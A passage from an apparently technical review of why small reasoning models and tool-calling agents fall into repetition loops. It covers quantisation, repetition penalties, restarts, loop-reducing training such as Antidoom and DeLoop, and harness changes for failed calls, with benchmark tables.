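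*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) found that 3-bit quantisation changed next-token probabilities most where the model was already uncertain. The quantised model often wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" at those points. With 3-bit AWQ, the 1.5B model distilled from R1 wrote 23,400 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 5,200 at 16 bits. It found the right answer and then abandoned it on 139 of the 500 problems, up from 19. At 4 bits, its reasoning stayed close to the original length. The study measured overthinking rather than exact repetition, but the two overlap, since Alimaskina and colleagues found that some loops begin after the model has written an answer.

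The closest evidence for agents comes from *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026). After 4-bit GPTQ quantization, Qwen3-4B wrote 13.3% more reasoning but made about as many tool calls (an average of 7.85, up from 7.56), so users wait longer.

### Penalties and restarts

The easiest remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has appeared recently. Jha used a variant called a presence penalty, with a strength of 1.5, on the pruned model. It cut the loops from 44 to 25 and raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 86 out of 120. The gain was smaller on a separate set of 124 problems, from 74 to 80, and could be due to chance. By default, llama.cpp applies the penalty only to the last 64 tokens, which is shorter than many of the repeated passages, so Jha extended the window to 20,480.

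A penalty of 1.5 divides the odds of choosing an already used token over a new one by about 4.5. This lowers a 50% chance of repetition to 18%, but a 99.9% chance only to 99.6%. The penalty can therefore stop a loop from starting but will seldom break an established one. It could also harm an agent, which often has to write the same tool name or order number several times.

A more selective approach is to penalise only words of hesitation. When Lotfi and colleagues penalised 50 such tokens, reasoning became 12 to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy mostly held or improved. *RATIO* (Bao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) chooses the tokens for each model and gives each token its own penalty. In the 3-bit AWQ version of the 1.5B model, this halved the length of the reasoning and raised average accuracy from 30.9% to 40.7%. Using the same penalty for all the tokens raised it to 37.8%.

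Software can also stop a looping response and start a new one. Jha's program does this as soon as the last part of a response repeats, allowing at most three responses per problem, including the first. On saved responses, the rule caught 72 of the 74 that had run to the token limit and would have wrongly stopped 2 of the 360 that succeeded. With the presence penalty already in use, restarting raised the number of solved problems from 89 to 104 out of 130. Restarting needs no training and little extra memory, so it would also suit a small agent.

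When the model gets stuck in a loop, Alimaskina and colleagues return the answer it wrote before the loop, if there is one, and otherwise let the 16-bit version solve the problem. This raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, but mostly because the 16-bit model solved the problems. A phone with room only for the 2-bit version can't use this method.

### Two ways to train loops away

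Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports the share of responses with loops after each stage of training:

| Stage | Responses with loops |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which includes reasoning examples | 15.74% |
| Imitation of written solutions | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Imitation hardly helped, as we would expect if the student has trouble learning the solutions it imitates. For preference training, the model wrote six responses to each prompt, five by random sampling and one by greedy decoding. Another language model scored them, and training made the best response more likely and the worst less likely. If any of the six contained a loop, training made that response less likely instead of the worst one, whatever its score. Liquid AI also penalized repeated sequences early in reinforcement learning.

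This approach requires generating six responses per prompt, scoring them, and generating many more during reinforcement learning. It adds little work for a developer who already plans both stages. Liquid AI did not test the loop penalty separately, so other parts of the training may have contributed to the improvement. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee less looping, since a version of Phi-4 reasoning with a small amount of it looped about as often (45%) as the version without it (43%).

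Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes Antidoom, a less compute-intensive way to fix a trained model. The model first answers prompts that tend to cause loops, and the software finds the token where the first repeat begins. It then selects up to 20 sensible alternatives from the model's list of likely tokens at that position. Training makes these alternatives more likely than the token that started the loop, while keeping the other probabilities close to their original values.

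Antidoom cut the loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the best small models on τ²-bench, it cut the rate under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%. For the Liquid AI model, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs, and training took one to two hours on a single GPU.

The most common token at the start of a loop was "the", which started 11.4% of them. "Wait" started only 2.6%, so banning it would not have worked. Antidoom limits how often common tokens appear in its training examples, because suppressing them too strongly harms reasoning. Training for too long also damages the model and can create new loops, so Liquid AI stops when the alternatives win in about 35% of the examples. A second round can then remove loops that start at other tokens.

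Antidoom raised the scores of both models without teaching them any missing step, so they must often have been able to solve the problem once they avoided the loop. After the repair, both models also did better at low temperatures than near 1, so part of the usual advantage of a higher temperature probably came from preventing loops. Working well at low temperatures is useful for agents, because a random choice can spoil a tool call. But Liquid AI gives no loop rates for quantised versions of the repaired models, and the results at 2 and 3 bits are a good reason to count the loops again after compression.

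## Why do agents repeat a tool call, and do frontier systems do it less?

An agent can keep repeating a tool call even if it never gets stuck in a text loop. It may have lost the record of the first call, copied a failed call from its own transcript, or gone back to check a result it already had. The best frontier systems seem to repeat calls less than small models do, but some frontier systems repeat them far more than weaker models. Summarising the agent's history increases repeated calls in almost every model tested.

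### Three identical searches

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count a step as a repeat if the agent makes an earlier call again with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result:

step t is a repeat if (callₜ, resultₜ) = (callᵢ, resultᵢ) for some earlier step i

A run contains an action loop if it has at least one repeat, and the loop rate is the share of runs with a loop. This rule is stricter than the one used by OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, which flags an agent as stuck only when the same call has returned the same result four times.

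In the paper's example, Qwen3-8B has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It calls `FindUnvisitedOnlineServer(start_row=3, start_col=0)`, and the tool returns the position 3,0. The agent should then call `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)`. Instead, it repeats the search twice during the run before marking the server, and gets 3,0 each time because the server is still unmarked. Once the server is marked, the same search could return a different server, so repeating it would no longer count as a loop.

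The task comes from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools, with a limit of 30 turns.

Agents also waste calls that aren't exact repeats. In one run shown in *CARE-PO* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model made 20 calls on a GAIA question and reached the call limit without answering. Only five of those calls brought it closer to an answer. But a slightly changed call is often a sensible second attempt. In CodeGym runs with the full history, Chen and colleagues found that near-duplicate calls were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, while exact repeats were more common in failed runs.

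Heavy quantisation can also make a model repeat tool calls, as in Hu's 2-bit Llama, or use every step allowed, as in Bielik-Minitron-7B at 3 bits.

### Loop rates with a full and a summarised history

When a transcript gets too long, the harness has to shorten it. In Chen and colleagues' tests of open models, this happens at 4,096 tokens. The harness keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model replaces everything in between with a summary. Small devices will need to do this often, because a long transcript can take up more memory than the model itself.

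The table shows loop rates on 300 CodeGym tasks, and how often runs with and without a loop failed when the harness summarised the history. (The failure rates for the two Qwen models come from other CodeGym tasks.)

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summarised | Failures with a loop | Failures without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 85% | 68% |
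| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 71% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 48% | 12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro loops least with the full history, but it is less than 8 points better than Qwen3-8B. The two lighter Gemini models loop more often than Qwen3-8B, even though their shorter runs give them fewer chances to loop.

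Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 1.9 times as often when the harness summarised its history. It looped in 61.9% of the 139 runs that became long enough for a summary, and in 33.1% of runs on the same tasks with its full history. Chen and colleagues report a ratio of 2.9 because they compare the 61.9% with the 21.3% in the table, but long runs contain more loops anyway, so the comparison on the same tasks is fairer. The harness summarised Gemini's history at 1,400 tokens because few of its runs would have reached 4,096. The ratio of 1.9 is close to the doubling in Qwen3-8B, whose history the harness summarised in nearly every run.

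Summarizing the history earlier leads to more looping. Qwen3-8B's loop rate was 51.0% when its history was summarized at 8,192 tokens and 64.7% when it was summarized at 2,048. Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, looping just as often with its full history as with a summary.

Runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one in every model for which Chen and colleagues compared the two. This is probably partly because hard tasks take longer, which makes both a failure and a repeated call more likely. In Qwen3-8B, runs with a loop had 10.5 more calls than the others, and only about 6.5 of those extra calls were repeats.

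### Frontier systems that repeat themselves

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between models. Its agents answer questions with tools that query a database or search Wikipedia. One version of the agent chooses one call at a time, and the other plans all its calls first and replans only if one fails. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent made the same call more than once, whatever it returned. The figures in brackets are for the agents that planned first.

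| Model | GrailQA (database) | GraphQ (database) | HotpotQA (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.3% (1.9%) | 35.8% (0.0%) | 45.5% (5.9%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.0% (0.3%) | 3.1% (0.3%) | 39.5% (6.3%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.1% (0.7%) | 1.4% (0.8%) | 0.6% (0.6%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.2% (2.6%) | 1.1% (1.6%) | 0.4% (1.5%) |

On two other sets of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash repeated calls in 5.5% and 10.0% of tasks. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, hardly ever repeated one, so general ability can't explain these differences.

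Gemini 3 Flash often repeated a call after it had failed or returned nothing. In one task, the agent had to find which of two film directors was also a writer and producer. It searched for John Schlesinger's occupations three times, in different words, and got an error each time. Its fourth search was identical to the third. When Otani and colleagues made the search tool less reliable, the model repeated calls in 66.9% of the HotpotQA tasks. Their harness doesn't use the models' native tool-calling formats, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

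Newer systems repeat tool calls less often, at least when they have their full history. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that require data from files, databases, documents and the web. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model GLM-4.7-Flash repeated an identical action in 28 to 29% of their runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did so less often, although they used tools in almost every run. These three were also the most accurate on every benchmark.

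The study also tested a stricter kind of history summarisation, in which the agent rewrites a short working memory after every step. This made both strong and weak models repeat actions more often. In an extreme case, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs on DataClaw, a set of business questions, reached 100 or more model calls with the working memory, while none did without it. The working memory also raised the cost eightfold.

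For example, GPT-5.5 had to find which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value for mining companies. With its full history, it answered in five to seven calls. With the working memory, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then used about 300 more actions verifying it.

When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 repeated an action, they were checking a value still in their working memory 81% of the time. They may do this because they see only the value and not the steps that led to it, so they can't tell how carefully they obtained it. Sourati and colleagues did not test this explanation.

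### When a failed call becomes more likely

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters were more likely to repeat a tool call when it had just failed.

The tests take place in a simulated office with 12 tools. Suppose the agent has to look up a contact and writes `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, although the argument should be called `name`. The tool returns an error, and the harness adds both the call and the error to the context. Gumaan measures how this changes the probability P that the model writes exactly the same call:

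corrective gain = ln P(call, before the attempt) − ln P(call, after the attempt and its error)

The gain is positive if the failure makes a repeat less likely. It was negative in every model, with an average of −17.4, or about −1.03 per token, so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable on average.

Those changes start from very low probabilities, so Gumaan also had the models choose between the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The last column below shows how often the model would repeat the failed call word for word if the software always took the most likely token. Under the same rule, the model never wrote that call before the attempt.

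| Model | Failed call, before | Failed call, after | Exact repeats, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

Only the SmolLM2 models often repeated the call exactly. The other models were more likely to write something outside the four choices, so the rise to 0.54 overstates the practical danger for them.

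To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral response that says only that the system recorded the call. This separates the effect of the call's text from the effect of the error message:

−(corrective gain) = effect of the call's text + effect of the error message

17.4 ≈ 14.5 + 2.8

The presence of the call's text therefore accounts for 83% of the total. The model tends to copy the call because it is in the context, much as earlier wrong sums led to new ones in the tests by Sinha and colleagues. The error message slightly increases repetition, perhaps because it names the tool and the argument again. In a second environment, where the models had to repair Python programs, error messages made them slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, but the copying effect was still far larger.

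Other tests support this explanation. Making the error message shorter or more detailed barely changed how often agents repeated the failed call, even when the message named the correct argument. Agents were more likely to repeat the call when the message quoted it or when it had failed twice. Most of the effect disappeared when the context contained a different failed call instead.

The effect is weaker in larger models of the same family. In SmolLM2, the gain rises from −23.9 at 135 million parameters to −13.9 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against trusting it, because leaving out a single model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion.

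### Should the agent see its earlier calls?

Gumaan's results suggest that hiding an earlier call from the agent may help, but Chen and colleagues found that it can make the agent much more likely to repeat the call. At 300 points in CodeGym runs, after the harness had summarised the history, they deleted the record of the latest completed call and its result. The chance that Qwen3-8B would repeat that call next rose from 3.3% to 48.8%.

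One reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues deleted completed calls, while Gumaan studied failed ones. An agent usually doesn't need to repeat a completed call because it has already received the result, but after a failed call it still lacks the result it wanted.

Another test by Chen and colleagues shows how much the result matters. They chose 150 points where Qwen3-8B had repeated a call and changed what the context contained:

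| Context | Qwen3-8B makes the call |
|---|---|
| History before it first made the call | 73.7% |
| Same, plus a note that it considered the call but did not make it | 73.9% |
| Same, but the note also gives the result | 29.0% |
| History just after it first made the call | 4.9% |
| Full history up to the later repeat | 16.5% |
| Same, with the record of the call deleted | 53.3% |

The text of the call alone made no difference here, unlike in Gumaan's much smaller models. This could mean that an 8B model copies less, but the note also included the information that the agent had not made the call yet, which is a good reason to make it. Running Gumaan's test on an 8B model would show whether it copies less.

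The two papers agree that, in a real run, a model repeats calls more often when the harness deletes the record of them. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each. When the harness kept failed calls in the context, 31% of the model's failed calls were exact repeats of an earlier failure, compared with 80% when the harness deleted them.

The model repeated failed calls because the software always took the most likely token and each failed call was deleted from the context. The model then had the same context as before, so it wrote the same call. If the first of six calls succeeds and the second fails, the last four calls repeat the second, so four of the five failures (80%) are repeats.

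Deleting a failed call from the context can increase repeats, even though seeing the call makes the model more likely to copy it, because deletion also removes the only sign that the call failed. In the test with four choices, Gumaan wrote the wrong calls, and the models were unlikely to make them on their own. Adding such a call to the context made it much more likely. In a real run, the failed call was the model's own first choice, so it is already likely without any record of it.

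A harness can avoid both problems by keeping the results of completed calls and describing failed calls without quoting them. The exact wording of a completed call's record seems to matter little. Qwen3-8B repeated a call in 15.3% of samples when it had the original record, 17.6% when it had a one-line description instead, and 43.3% when it had no record. Deleting a failed call after the agent has corrected it, as Sinha and colleagues' results suggest, is less risky because the correction stays in the context.

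But even a complete record doesn't prevent loops over a long run. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its runs with the full history. With summaries, 25.2% of its runs repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in the context. Listing every completed call in the summary or adding a warning against repeating calls hardly helped. Loop rates with these changes were 52.0% to 62.7%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary summaries.

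### Changes to the harness

Gumaan compared six harnesses with Qwen2.5-0.5B. A run ends in a loop here if the model repeats an action and runs out of steps.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat a failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat it | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Delete both | 33% | 80% | 67% |
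| Describe the failure without quoting the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keep both and block exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Describe the failure and block exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

The harness supplies the description as a short line, such as "an argument name was not recognised", so no extra model is needed. The block works during generation by preventing the model from producing the last token of a call that has already failed.

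Neither remedy helped the model solve more tasks. The fall from 42% to 33% is a difference of only two tasks out of 24 and could easily be chance. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14 without clearly reducing repeats, and Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation for this.

Blocking exact repeats of a call can also lead the model to write a useless variation. In one run, the standard harness let the model write the same faulty `write_file` call five times. With the block, the model repeated the call but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. This small model also wrote ordinary sentences instead of calling a tool in 18% of its actions.

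Chen and colleagues tested a different way to block repeats with Qwen3-8B. Their harness does not run a repeated call and instead returns the earlier result with a warning. This reduced the share of runs in which a repeated call was executed to 5.7%. But the model still issued a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before, and it used as many steps and solved no more tasks.

A block like this can also keep the agent from getting new information. In the server example, the old search result would be wrong after the agent marks a server, so the agent may need to repeat the search. Before any training or blocking, about three in ten of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new. A better harness would allow a repeat whenever another action could have changed the result.

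Random sampling reduces text loops, but it didn't reduce action loops. Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3% at a temperature of 0.7, and to 65.7% with a repetition penalty. The share of tasks it solved also rose by about 4 points with each setting, another sign that fewer loops and more solved tasks don't always go together.

A harness can also send the agent a reminder when it repeats itself. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that uses open models to analyse DNA sequencing data, the model sometimes repeated a call instead of finishing. A reminder that made it summarise its results stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. A similar reminder did not help Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, where the loop rate was 58.7% and the runs were no shorter. This may be because RADAgent's model had usually finished its work and only had to stop, while an agent in the middle of a task has to find a better action.

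*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested reminders on 90 bug-fixing tasks with three models. In one case, the agent ran the same search three times, received a reminder and switched to running the tests. Depending on the kind of help, agents made a real change of approach after 62 to 91% of justified warnings about a longer unproductive stretch. Short reminders worked best overall. But the agents fixed about as many bugs as before, so escaping one unproductive pattern was often not enough to fix the bug.

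Planning all its calls in advance nearly stopped Gemini 3 Flash from repeating them on the database questions, and raised its accuracy on GrailQA from 69.1% to 84.5%. Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to change its approach after a failure if it has to rewrite the rest of its plan. The method suits tasks where the agent can foresee which calls it needs. It may suit small models less, since they do badly on long plans.

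Some loops continue only because the harness has no limit on retries. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 74 possible endless loops in a scan of the code of 6,549 agent projects. A typical one prompts the model again until its output can be read, however many attempts that takes. Repair prompts like those that helped Gemma-4-31B therefore need a maximum number of attempts.

### Training an agent on its own loops

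None of these harness changes teaches the model to choose a better action. Chen and colleagues' method, DeLoop, does this with examples from the agent's own runs. The software finds a repeated call and pairs it with the first later action that is different and not itself a repeat. In the server example, the repeated search is the bad action and `MarkVisited` is the good one. Training then makes the good action more likely than the bad one in the context just before the repeat:

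loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(good) / p₀(good)) − ln(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the model's current probability of an action, p₀ is its probability before training, σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.05. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the good action becomes more probable relative to the bad one. No one has to label the actions or know the right answer to the task. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 83% came from runs that failed.

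All the results below are for runs with history summarisation:

| Model | Loop rate, before → after | Tasks solved, before → after | Steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
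| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Qwen3-8B almost stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks, so loops can't have caused most of its failures. The 14B and 32B models each gained about 7 points, most of what they had lost through summarisation. They could probably finish tasks more often once they stopped repeating calls.

The trained 8B model's runs are shorter partly because it gives up sooner. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained one submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%, but it took the recorded good action no more often than before. Training mainly made the bad action less likely. Stopping earlier seems to have done little harm. On the 164 tasks where the trained model averaged four steps or fewer, both versions solved 30.1%, but the untrained one took 13 steps. The trained model also repeated fewer calls at every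 stage of a run, so shorter runs don't fully explain its lower loop rate.

Too much training makes the model give up, so a low loop rate is a poor goal by itself. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it stopped after an average of 1.6 steps and solved 19.3% of the tasks.

Adding pairs from household and terminal tasks gave a better balance for the 8B model, which then solved 30.3% of the CodeGym tasks and looped in 10.1% of runs. It also looped less in other environments, though the benefit varied. In a web research test, its loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. In a simulated science laboratory, its loop rate fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the share of tasks it solved dropped from 3.5% to 1.5%.
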